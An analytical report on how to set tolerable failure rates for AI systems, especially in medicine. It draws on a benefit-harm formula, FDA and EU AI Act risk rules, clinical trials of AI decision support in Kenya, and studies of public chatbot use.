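
### Notes, pumps and proofs

Let a correct result be worth 1 unit. Suppose the comparator is worth 0.5 units, correcting a caught failure subtracts 1 unit, and a serious injury to a patient cancels out the value of 10,000 correct results.

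If 1 in 100 uncaught errors in consultation notes leads to such an injury, the average harm per uncaught error is 10,000 ÷ 100, so H = 100. That rate is probably pessimistic, because slightly fewer than 1 in 100 medication errors in the Boston hospital did any harm. If doctors sign the notes unread, f* = 0.5 / 101, or about 0.5%. If they catch 90% of the errors, f* = 0.5 / (1 + 10 + 0.9), or about 4.2%.

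For an AI agent that adjusts a drug pump overnight, we can count any dose high enough to cause a serious injury as a failure. If nobody checks the dose, every failure injures someone and H = 10,000. The tolerable rate is then 0.5 / 10,001, or about 1 in 20,000.

| Use | H | Share of failures caught | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that doctors sign unread | 100 | 0% | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
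| Notes with weak checking | 100 | 33% | 0.7% (1 in 136) |
| Notes with very good checking | 100 | 90% | 4.2% (1 in 24) |
| Overnight drug pump | 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

An injury has the same weight in every row. The pump's limit is 100 times stricter than the limit for unread notes because every pump failure injures someone, while only 1 in 100 errors in the notes does.

Chanda's physicians caught only about a third of the tool's errors, so the 33% row fits the evidence better than the 90% row. Checking at that level hardly raises the tolerable rate above what it would be if nobody read the notes.

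When the Lean program checks a mathematical proof, d = 1 and H drops out of the formula. If there is no other way to get the proof (V = 0) and a failed attempt costs a hundredth of what the proof is worth, then f* = 1 / 1.01, or about 99%.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the notes with very good checking and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Tolerable failure rate |
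|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| An uncaught failure costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.5% |
| Doctors catch none of the failures instead of 90% | 0.5% |
| Doctors catch 99% of the failures instead of 90% | 16.7% |
| The comparator is worth 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Correcting a caught failure costs 10 instead of 1 | 2.5% |

H matters most when comparing uses because it varies most. The harm from a misspelled street name and the harm from a fatal overdose differ by many powers of ten, and no other input has a range close to that. Within a single use, though, the work largely determines H, and the hospital has more control over the detection share. Raising that share from 90% to 99% cuts the errors that get through by a factor of ten and makes the tolerable rate four times as high.

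The comparator also matters a great deal when it is nearly as good as a perfect tool. If doctors' own notes are worth 0.9, the AI can add little value, and even a low failure rate could make it worse than the notes.

The formula counts the effort of correcting the errors that doctors catch, but not the effort of reading every note to find them. If reading reduces the benefit of each note by r, the top of the fraction becomes B − V − r. With r = 0.3, the tolerable rate in the 90% case falls from 4.2% to 1.7%, and with r = 0.5 the tool is no longer worth having at any failure rate. Since the main benefit of a note-taking tool is the time it saves, requiring doctors to check its output slowly and carefully could cancel the whole benefit.

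### Where the weights could come from

The weights in these examples are invented. Drug companies that want better weights can use multi-criteria decision analysis. A team lists the main benefits and harms, weights each by how much it matters, combines that weight with how often it occurs, and compares the total benefit with the total harm.

*A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* (Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drug company AstraZeneca prepares to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. Its teams aim for at most two or three key benefits and six to eight key risks, and define them so that none overlap. Otherwise, they might count one brain hemorrhage twice, as a cardiovascular event the drug failed to prevent and as a case of severe bleeding.

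The method can show when a disagreement about weights doesn't affect the choice. Of the two best versions of the note-writing tool that Asgari and colleagues tested, one made 10 more major omissions than the other but 1 fewer major hallucination. It is better only if a hallucination is more than ten times as bad as an omission. People who put the figure below ten can therefore agree on the other version, even if they disagree about the exact figure.

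The weights often decide the result, but Sullivan and colleagues know of no consensus on the best weighting system. They found that assigning numbers to benefits and risks was the biggest difficulty for their own staff. They also accept that outsiders may want someone more independent than the company, such as a patient group, to do this.

Another option is to ask patients. In a well-known study backed by the FDA, *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (2015), Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about hypothetical weight-loss devices. The devices differed in features such as how much weight people would lose, how long they would keep it off, the side effects and the risk of death. Respondents repeatedly chose between devices, and the researchers used their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to them.

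They used these estimates to build a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss that would make a given risk acceptable, and the greatest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years.

That result implies a value for H. If the patient is only just willing to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from the device in exchange for the weight loss, then death is about 10,000 times as bad as the weight loss is good, leaving aside the device's other drawbacks. The multiple would be higher for more cautious patients.

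The FDA used the survey in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the main trial, people with a working device lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's 10-point target. The agency cited the survey as evidence that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss they could expect.

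In its guidance on drugs, the FDA says preference studies are especially helpful when the risks are large or uncertain compared with the benefits, when patients disagree with one another, or when patients and doctors are likely to value different benefits. A preference study cannot make up for a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.

Surveys like these would suit an AI system whose users bear its risks, such as a chatbot that answers health questions. They are less suitable when one person gets the benefit and another the harm. A note-taking tool saves the doctor time, but the patient suffers if the note is wrong. Software that sorts job applications saves the employer money, but a qualified applicant it rejects may never find out why. A survey of doctors or employers would probably set H too low.

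### What the formula assumes

The formula puts harms and benefits on one scale. A hospital that uses the tool has already weighed doctors' time against patients' injuries, whether or not it wrote anything down, though many people doubt that the two belong on the same scale. Running the formula backwards shows what the hospital must have assumed. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, about 17% of notes contained a major hallucination. Suppose a hospital accepted that rate, doctors caught a third of the bad notes, and the other values stayed as before. Its decision would make sense only if the harm from an uncaught bad note were no greater than the benefit of about 2.4 good notes, a figure few hospitals would defend in public.

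The objection is more convincing when the harm is a violation of someone's rights. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, asks how much bias or intrusion into privacy could count as acceptable, and notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for such harms. If a tool for sorting job applicants wrongly rejects women more often than men, faster hiring for everyone else does not compensate the women it rejects. It seems better to make equal treatment a separate requirement that the tool has to meet before anyone works out f*.

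A second difficulty is that nobody knows H precisely. A hospital that is unsure of H has to average the possible harms before it calculates the limit. Suppose it thinks an uncaught failure is equally likely to do 100 or 10,000 units of harm, and that nobody will catch any failures. The expected harm is 5,050, nearly all of it from the worse possibility, which gives a limit of about 0.01%. The hospital might naturally calculate a limit for each possibility instead, 0.5% and 0.005%, and average the two. That would give about 0.25%, which is 25 times too high.

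The formula also relies on expected value, so it counts 10,000 trivial annoyances as equal to one injury that is 10,000 times as bad. This is reasonable for mistakes that are small, frequent and independent, because the average harm over a million notes will be very close to the expected value. It is less reasonable when many failures happen together. A faulty software update can cause the same mistake in every clinic on the same morning, whereas tired doctors make different mistakes on different days. An average over many uses is a poor guide to the risk of a failure that could kill thousands of people at once.

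An average can also hide who gains and who loses. FDA reviewers may consider whether the patients most likely to suffer a serious side effect are also the ones most likely to benefit. A note-taking tool could save time in every consultation but make most of its errors with patients who have a strong accent. The average would look fine even though those patients were worse off.

### Why regulators avoid a single number

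The FDA doesn't require a calculation like this for every drug, because it considers the judgment inevitably subjective and its four-row framework often sufficient. Companies may submit further calculations when the tradeoffs are complicated, but the FDA uses the results only to inform its decision. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working groups bring together regulators, companies and academics, takes a similar approach. Its *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025) classes quantitative analysis as "additional" and includes a decision tree for when to use it.

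The agency's main reason is that a calculation is only as reliable as its data and assumptions. If a company's trials never tested whether a safety measure works, no later analysis can supply that evidence. Bias is also a risk, because an analyst who has already seen the results can pick weights that favor the drug. The guidance therefore recommends that companies fix their method in advance.

A single number can also look more exact than it is. Because all the inputs are rough estimates, a hospital that sets its limit at 4.2% has no good reason to buy a tool that fails 4.1% of the time and reject one that fails 4.3%. The calculation is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. If two managers disagree about whether H is 100 or 200, the limit is either 4.2% or 2.3%, and a tool that fails 1% of the time passes in both cases. A tool that fails 3% of the time passes only if H is 100,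 so the managers need to settle their disagreement before deciding whether to buy it.

### "Acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has come closer than the FDA to requiring a number, although it lets companies choose it. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Article 9 of the Act requires these providers to reduce a system's risks until someone judges the remaining, or "residual", risk acceptable, but lawyers disagree about what "acceptable" means.

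The dispute began with the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021, which would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always take one more precaution and the draft gave no principled point at which to stop.

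Their best evidence comes from medical devices. Like the draft AI Act, European device law requires companies to reduce risks as far as possible, but unlike the draft, it makes an exception for reductions that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For instance, a maker of electrosurgical tools does not have to reduce the power so far that the tool stops working.

The Commission had also interpreted the device rule strictly before. In 2010, it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and a revised version required them to reduce risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where companies should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that a rule meant to inspire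 trust had encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

They preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. Courts there consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how burdensome a precaution would be, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Very low speed limits, for example, would prevent many road deaths but make cars nearly useless. One established test of this kind requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Companies may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly out of proportion to the risk, so doubtful cases are decided in favor of safety.

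The note-taking tool shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose it fails in 2% of notes and doctors catch 90% of the failures, which is well within the 4.2% limit. An available fix would cut the failure rate to 1% of notes. With the earlier weights, the fix is worth about 0.12 of a correct note for every note the tool writes.

- Under a plain cost-benefit test, the provider must make the fix if it costs less than 0.12 per note.
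- Under the "reasonably practicable" test, the provider must pay more than that. If "grossly out of proportion" means three times the benefit, the limit is about 0.36.
- Under "as far as possible", read strictly, the provider must make the fix at any price. At 0.4 per note, the tool would be worth less than the notes doctors write themselves, and patients would lose a tool that was already doing more good than harm.

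So f* is only an upper limit on the failure rate. A hospital can use it to decide whether to adopt the tool, but a law like Article 9 also concerns how much further the provider must reduce the risk once the tool is good enough to use.

A serious objection to reasonableness, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss at length, is that someone has to judge what a risk to other people's rights is worth, and a company has an obvious interest in the answer. They cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. The "as far as possible" standard at least appears to take that judgment away from the company.

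Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that the strict wording only hands the judgment to someone else. In practice, companies would show that they had done everything possible by following industry practice and technical standards, and the bodies that write those standards consist mostly of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather see benefit and harm weighed openly, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. This seems right, but it depends on regulators being willing to state what they consider acceptable, and the FDA's reluctance to do so suggests that many would avoid it.

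The final law is a compromise. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the wording in force, which requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text leaves out "reasonably" there. The article does limit its scope to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information. The Parliament had also proposed that providers weigh their safety measures against the system's benefits, but the final article doesn't mention benefits.

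Teichmann nevertheless reads it as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which providers may stop reducing risk when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, however, lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's faults. Teichmann's reading would work better in practice, since it is hard to judge a risk acceptable without considering what people get in return. But the article's text doesn't include that comparison, and a court could reject the reading.

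Article 9 requires numbers in one place, paragraph 8, under which providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will therefore have to write down in advance how often the software may fail. The article does not specify how to choose the figure or what would make it too high.

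### When Article 9 will apply

Companies do not have to follow Article 9 yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

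The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change. It is dated July 8, 2026, and entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not alter the wording of Article 9. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels has only gained time.

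One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The law presumes that a company following these standards is complying. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by late October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A company that wants to set its failure threshold for December 2027 has no official risk management standard to work from.

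## Compared with what: human error, no service and the cost of delay

A company setting a failure threshold needs to know what people would do without its product, since that determines V in the break-even formula. The comparator may be an expert, an average worker, a web search or nothing at all. If a human would do the same job at the same cost, and human mistakes do as much damage as the tool's, the formula allows the tool to fail as often as the human does.

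A hypothetical chatbot tells people whether a symptom needs a doctor. Doing nothing scores 0, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −4. The error rates are invented.

| What the person would do otherwise | How often that goes wrong | Tolerable failure rate for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a specialist | 3% | 3% |
| Ask an average clinician | 15% | 15% |
| Search the web | 40% | 40% |
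| Nothing | – | 20% |

A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time should not replace the specialist, but it is better than every other option in the table. At 30%, it would still help people who would otherwise search the web, because their searches mislead them even more often, but it would harm people who would otherwise do nothing.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

In poorer countries, the alternative to AI is often a stretched health service. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. In Kenya, most primary care patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship.

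*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when clinical officers at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, got a tool called AI Consult. While the officer fills in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert before continuing but can then ignore the advice.

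Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in early 2025, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published numbers needed to treat imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

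Clinicians using an AI tool made treatment errors in half of their visits, but they made more errors without it. Somebody who heard only the first finding might want to ban the tool.

The results call for caution, partly because the physicians judged written records and may have counted some poor notes as poor care. When two of them rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and helped analyze it. In the first month, officers ignored many red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. To obtain the benefit, Penda then had to coach the officers and show them how they compared with their colleagues.

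Agweyu and colleagues then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. They randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool as better.

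The officers did not make full use of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers, who this time received no incentives to use the tool, fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts and ignored 232.

The comparator helps explain the disappointing result. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better, even when the clinician makes a mistake, so a tool can remove many errors and still have little effect on a failure rate of 2%. An average over two weeks can also miss a rare but large benefit. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer credits AI Consult with the referral of an infant with a heart defect to a specialist: "That child would have just gone home." The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than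 100,000 patients.

For Penda, a small benefit might be enough to justify using the model. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, although neither figure includes the cost of building and running the system.

### People with chatbots at home

The officers in Kenya could judge the advice they got, but members of the public find this harder. Bean, Payne and colleagues showed this in an experiment at Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

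The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. One group had help from GPT-4o, one from Llama 3 and one from Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
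| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right response about as often as people with a chatbot. The control group was better at identifying a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of no more than about 48%.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. The models also suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones. When two users described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

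Doctors fill gaps in a patient's story by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with models that played patients. These models identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores hardly predicted where real people would struggle.

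So a developer could truthfully report that its model missed the condition in 5% of cases, while people using the model missed it in about two-thirds. A benefit-risk assessment should compare the failure rate of people using the model with that of the same kind of people without it. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, argues for tests on real users "just as we require clinical trials for new medications" (quoted by mivision (2026)).

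These models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge, but that may not fix the problems in their conversations with users. Newer products have also made serious mistakes even without a confused user. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. These rates come without a comparator, so although they look intolerable, the public may do as badly with a search engine.

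In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage and says that clinicians still have the advantage. This is good advice for anyone who can easily see a clinician. People who would search the web instead have less to gain from it, since the Oxford control group chose the right response no more often than the chatbot users did.

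Users with some training can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But even experts using a model can be less accurate than the model alone. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did better with the tool than without it, but were right about 5 percentage points less often than the tool alone.

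### Deaths from approval and deaths from refusal

If a regulator had barred AI Consult until somebody proved that it made patients healthier, Penda's clinics would still be waiting for it. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA is too willing to make people wait for drugs. They think it gives too much weight to errors of commission (approving a drug that kills people) compared with errors of omission (refusing a drug that would have saved people), partly because it gets blamed for errors of commission.

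They put the argument in a simple model. A drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. If deaths from the drug count *w* times as much as deaths it would prevent, the drug is acceptable when

i > wr.

With w = 1.5, a drug that kills 10 patients in 100 must save at least 15. A regulator using that weight would refuse a drug that saves 14, so 4 more patients in every 100 would die. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would set w at 1 and accept any drug that raises the overall chance of survival.

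They illustrate this with the case of Zeckhauser's wife, Sally, who had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors were reluctant to perform a bone marrow transplant because the procedure itself killed 4% of patients. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The couple went ahead, and she recovered.

The evidence that the FDA behaves this way is weaker than the theory. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call their account of the agency "stylized" and admit that outsiders cannot easily see how it strikes the balance. They point to drugs that reached Europe years before the United States. But they also report that the FDA's median review time roughly halved between 1993 and 2003, to about 12 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority ones. They add that a later study found no clear American lag on average.

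Their second argument concerns uncertainty. Suppose an old treatment has a known 50% chance of making a patient healthy in each of two periods. A new one has an unknown chance, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so its average is also 50%. A patient who tries the new treatment and gets well should stay on it, because its estimated chance of working has risen to two-thirds. A patient who stays ill can switch to the old one. This gives 1.08 healthy periods on average, compared with 1 for the old treatment alone. A regulator that avoids approving drugs with uncertain benefits gives up the chance to learn that some of them are very good.

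### The cost of delaying AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Kevin Hassett's May 2026 remark, applies the argument about omission to AI. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and officials ignore the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting. The essay argues that delaying an AI model could do even more damage because people would use it for so many things, from reading scans to finding security flaws.

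The essay is right about omission, and any assessment of an AI system should count what people lose while they wait for it. But the essay exaggerates the likely wait. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to reach registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. Most of the drug's years go into discovery and testing. The FDA's review takes months, although even a six-month review would take up about half the time a model stays current.

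A delay is also easier to reverse than some releases. A regulator can end a delay whenever the evidence improves, although this comes too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. Penda could switch off AI Consult in a day if it proved harmful, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The learning argument holds only if someone notices that the new treatment is failing and can go back to the old one. Many AI applications meet both conditions, but a published model that helps people build weapons does not meet the second.

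Estimating the cost of delay also requires estimating a product's benefit, and the people who build or sell the product are often too optimistic about it. Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, so a six-month delay would mean 11,000 more visits with such an error. In the later trial, the estimated effect on patients ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 to 1 more. Penda has roughly 200,000 visits in six months, so the delay might have caused as many as 2,600 treatment failures or prevented as many as 200.

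The same caution applies to Sally Zeckhauser's treatment decision, which was reasonable given her doctors' guess of a 10-point gain. Randomized trials later found that such transplants did not significantly improve overall survival in high-risk breast cancer. If the true gain was below 4 points, the doctors' reluctance was justified even with w set at 1.

### Should AI have to make fewer errors than people?

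Many people would reject the rule that a tool may fail as often as the human it replaces. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues became interested in the question after their Copenhagen hospital started using AI to diagnose knee arthritis from X-rays and it misdiagnosed the first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), they asked the radiology department's staff what rate of such mistakes they would accept from humans and from AI. The 44 respondents would accept, on average, 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

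In earlier tests, human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, and the AI had done so in 13%. A department that applied its staff's limits strictly would therefore reject the AI and keep human readers who were about as likely to be wrong. The survey was small and informal, but larger ones had similar results. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians and the general public in Sweden for *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, and both groups wanted medical AI to be more accurate than humans. Fewer than half of the people invited took part, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*.

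Some of this is a double standard. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* said they would forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer because humans make mistakes, but most expected technology to make none. A missed cancer is equally dangerous in both cases. In the same paper, Arvidsson and colleagues note that AI could be useful without outperforming humans, for example by reducing workloads or giving more people access to care.

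The weakest argument for a stricter standard is based on errors per company. House of Ethics' *AIs and the principle of proportionate benefits* describes a hypothetical case in which self-driving cars cut Britain's annual road deaths from 1,600 to 960, split among five manufacturers. It proposes that each manufacturer should aim to cause no more deaths than a single average person does now, about 0.00003 a year. Five manufacturers meeting that target would together kill one person roughly every 6,000 years. If a government made this a condition of approval, 640 more people would die each year while it waited than if it had approved the cars.

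One better reason for strictness is that AI makes mistakes people would not. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system at 66 out of 100 when it missed people who were hard to see, but at 53 when it missed people whom a human would easily spot. The lower rating is partly sensible, since a strange mistake suggests that tests may have missed others like it. Such mistakes matter more on a train with no driver, because a human watching the track would probably catch them.

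Second opinions provide another reason. If two doctors each miss a disease 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only 1% of cases. Two clinics that use the same model will tend to miss it in the same patients, so the second visit adds little. For a patient who would have seen two doctors, the fair comparator is closer to 1% than to 10%. In practice the gap between one doctor and two is smaller, because a case that is hard for one doctor is often hard for the next.

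Accountability is harder to express as an error rate. A patient can complain about a doctor or sue, which gives the doctor a reason to be careful. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents said the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI. But a doctor who misses most of a tool's errors, as the physicians in Chanda's study did, is a poor safeguard. Holding that doctor responsible would mostly give patients somebody to blame. It would make more sense for the hospital or the developer to compensate the people the tool still injures, since a lower error rate does not help them.

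People also seem less attached to a human decision-maker when they have to choose between specific services. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked services that differed in several ways. The error rate and whether anyone checked the result mattered much more to them than whether a human or an AI made the decision, and they hardly cared whether the checker was human.

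In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job applicants strongly preferred systems that involved a human to ones that left the decision to AI. The preference was about 29 percentage points when the system made errors in 10% of cases, the same at 20%, and 24 points at 30%. If applicants wanted a human mainly to correct mistakes, the preference should have grown as mistakes became more common. They also valued being able to opt out of AI screening and wanted an audit for bias, whatever the error rate, so an employer can't satisfy them just by buying more accurate software.

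## Approving a use rather than a model: indications and general-purpose AI

Researchers could compare Penda's clinics with and without AI Consult because the tool had a defined use, which was to check the work of clinical officers in primary care. They therefore knew which visits to count and which mistakes to look for. A general-purpose model has no single defined use, and some people conclude that nobody can set a tolerable failure rate for one. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem and handle it by approving drugs for specific uses.

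### Indications and off-label use

An indication is the use and population for which a regulator has approved a product, as written on its label. The FDA approves a drug for a particular indication, such as high blood pressure in adults, rather than in general. If the company later wants to sell the same drug for migraine in teenagers, it needs new evidence, because the disease, the alternatives, the benefit and the likely harms are all different.

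Off-label use means using an approved product for a purpose or population outside its indication. American doctors may legally do this, and it is often sensible. In the early 1970s, for example, doctors who prescribed propranolol for high blood pressure were using it off-label. A drug's manufacturer generally may not promote it for such uses.

Off-label use is common, and most of it has little evidence behind it. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in American doctors' offices in 2001 was off-label. About 73% of that off-label use, or about 15% of all use of these drugs, had little or no scientific support.

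A drug's safety in a given use seems to depend more on the evidence for that use than on whether the use is approved. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) reports on about 46,000 patients followed in Quebec. There were 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 patient-months for approved uses and 21.7 for off-label uses without strong evidence. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones.

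### Intended use in device law

Most medical AI that needs a regulator's permission gets it under medical device law, where the equivalent concept is "intended use". In the United States, this means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's label. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements and from how it designed and distributes the product. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines intended use by the label, the instructions, the advertising and the maker's own clinical evaluation. Two companies could therefore sell identical software, one for drafting letters and one for detecting cancer, and only the second would be selling a medical device.

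*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that in the EU, a product's intended use determines the rest of the safety work. The maker of a lung cancer detector has to specify which stages of cancer it detects, who will use it, in what setting, and for which patients. The maker then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the sale, the maker must watch for off-label use and, if it finds any, check whether the risks are still acceptable.

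A narrow list of approved uses can exclude others that would benefit patients. Dreyer and Hillis (2026), in *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, complain that one algorithm for reading chest X-rays identifies 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the United States. They see this as a sign that the FDA's rules are out of date. Whether they are right depends on how well the algorithm detects each of the other 119 findings, which the total doesn't show.

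### The breadth objection

The argument against setting a rate for a general-purpose model has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A tolerable failure rate needs a defined use, because the benefit, the harm, the detection share and the comparator all depend on the use.
2. A general-purpose model has no closed list of uses.
3. So nobody can set a tolerable failure rate for the model.

A made-up month of chatbot use illustrates the problem.

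| Use | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and emails | 990,000 | 0.5% | 4,950 |
| Questions about drug doses | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.695% | 6,950 |

One in five people who ask about a dose gets a wrong answer, even though the overall failure rate is under 0.7%. An update could lower the overall failure rate while making the dangerous use worse. If the failure rate fell to 0.2% for drafting and rose to 40% for doses, the overall rate would drop to about 0.6%.

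Weighting failures by severity does not make a single figure adequate for judging the whole chatbot. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a correct result is worth 1 unit, the comparator is worth 0.5, and nobody catches the failures. A failure does 1 unit of harm in drafting and 100 in dosing. The break-even formula then gives a failure limit of 25% for drafting and about 0.5% for dosing. The chatbot is far below the drafting limit but exceeds the dosing limit by a factor of about 40. Compared with doing without the chatbot, drafting adds 485,100 units and dosing subtracts 197,000, for a net gain of 288,100. A regulator judging the chatbot as a whole would therefore approve it. If the regulator instead judged each use separately, it would approve drafting and stop dosing, which would leave the public 197,000 units better off than approving both.

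Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it rules out only a single rate for the whole model. Each important use could still have its own rate. Drugs have no closed list of uses either, as the 21% figure shows, and the FDA still approves them.

The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a doctor with training and legal responsibility usually decides on a drug's new uses, while anybody can give a chatbot a new use by typing a sentence. MedTech Dive notes that open-ended inputs and multiple tasks make it harder to know where a device's intended use ends. Any reply to the breadth objection therefore has to work for products that the public uses directly, most obviously ChatGPT.

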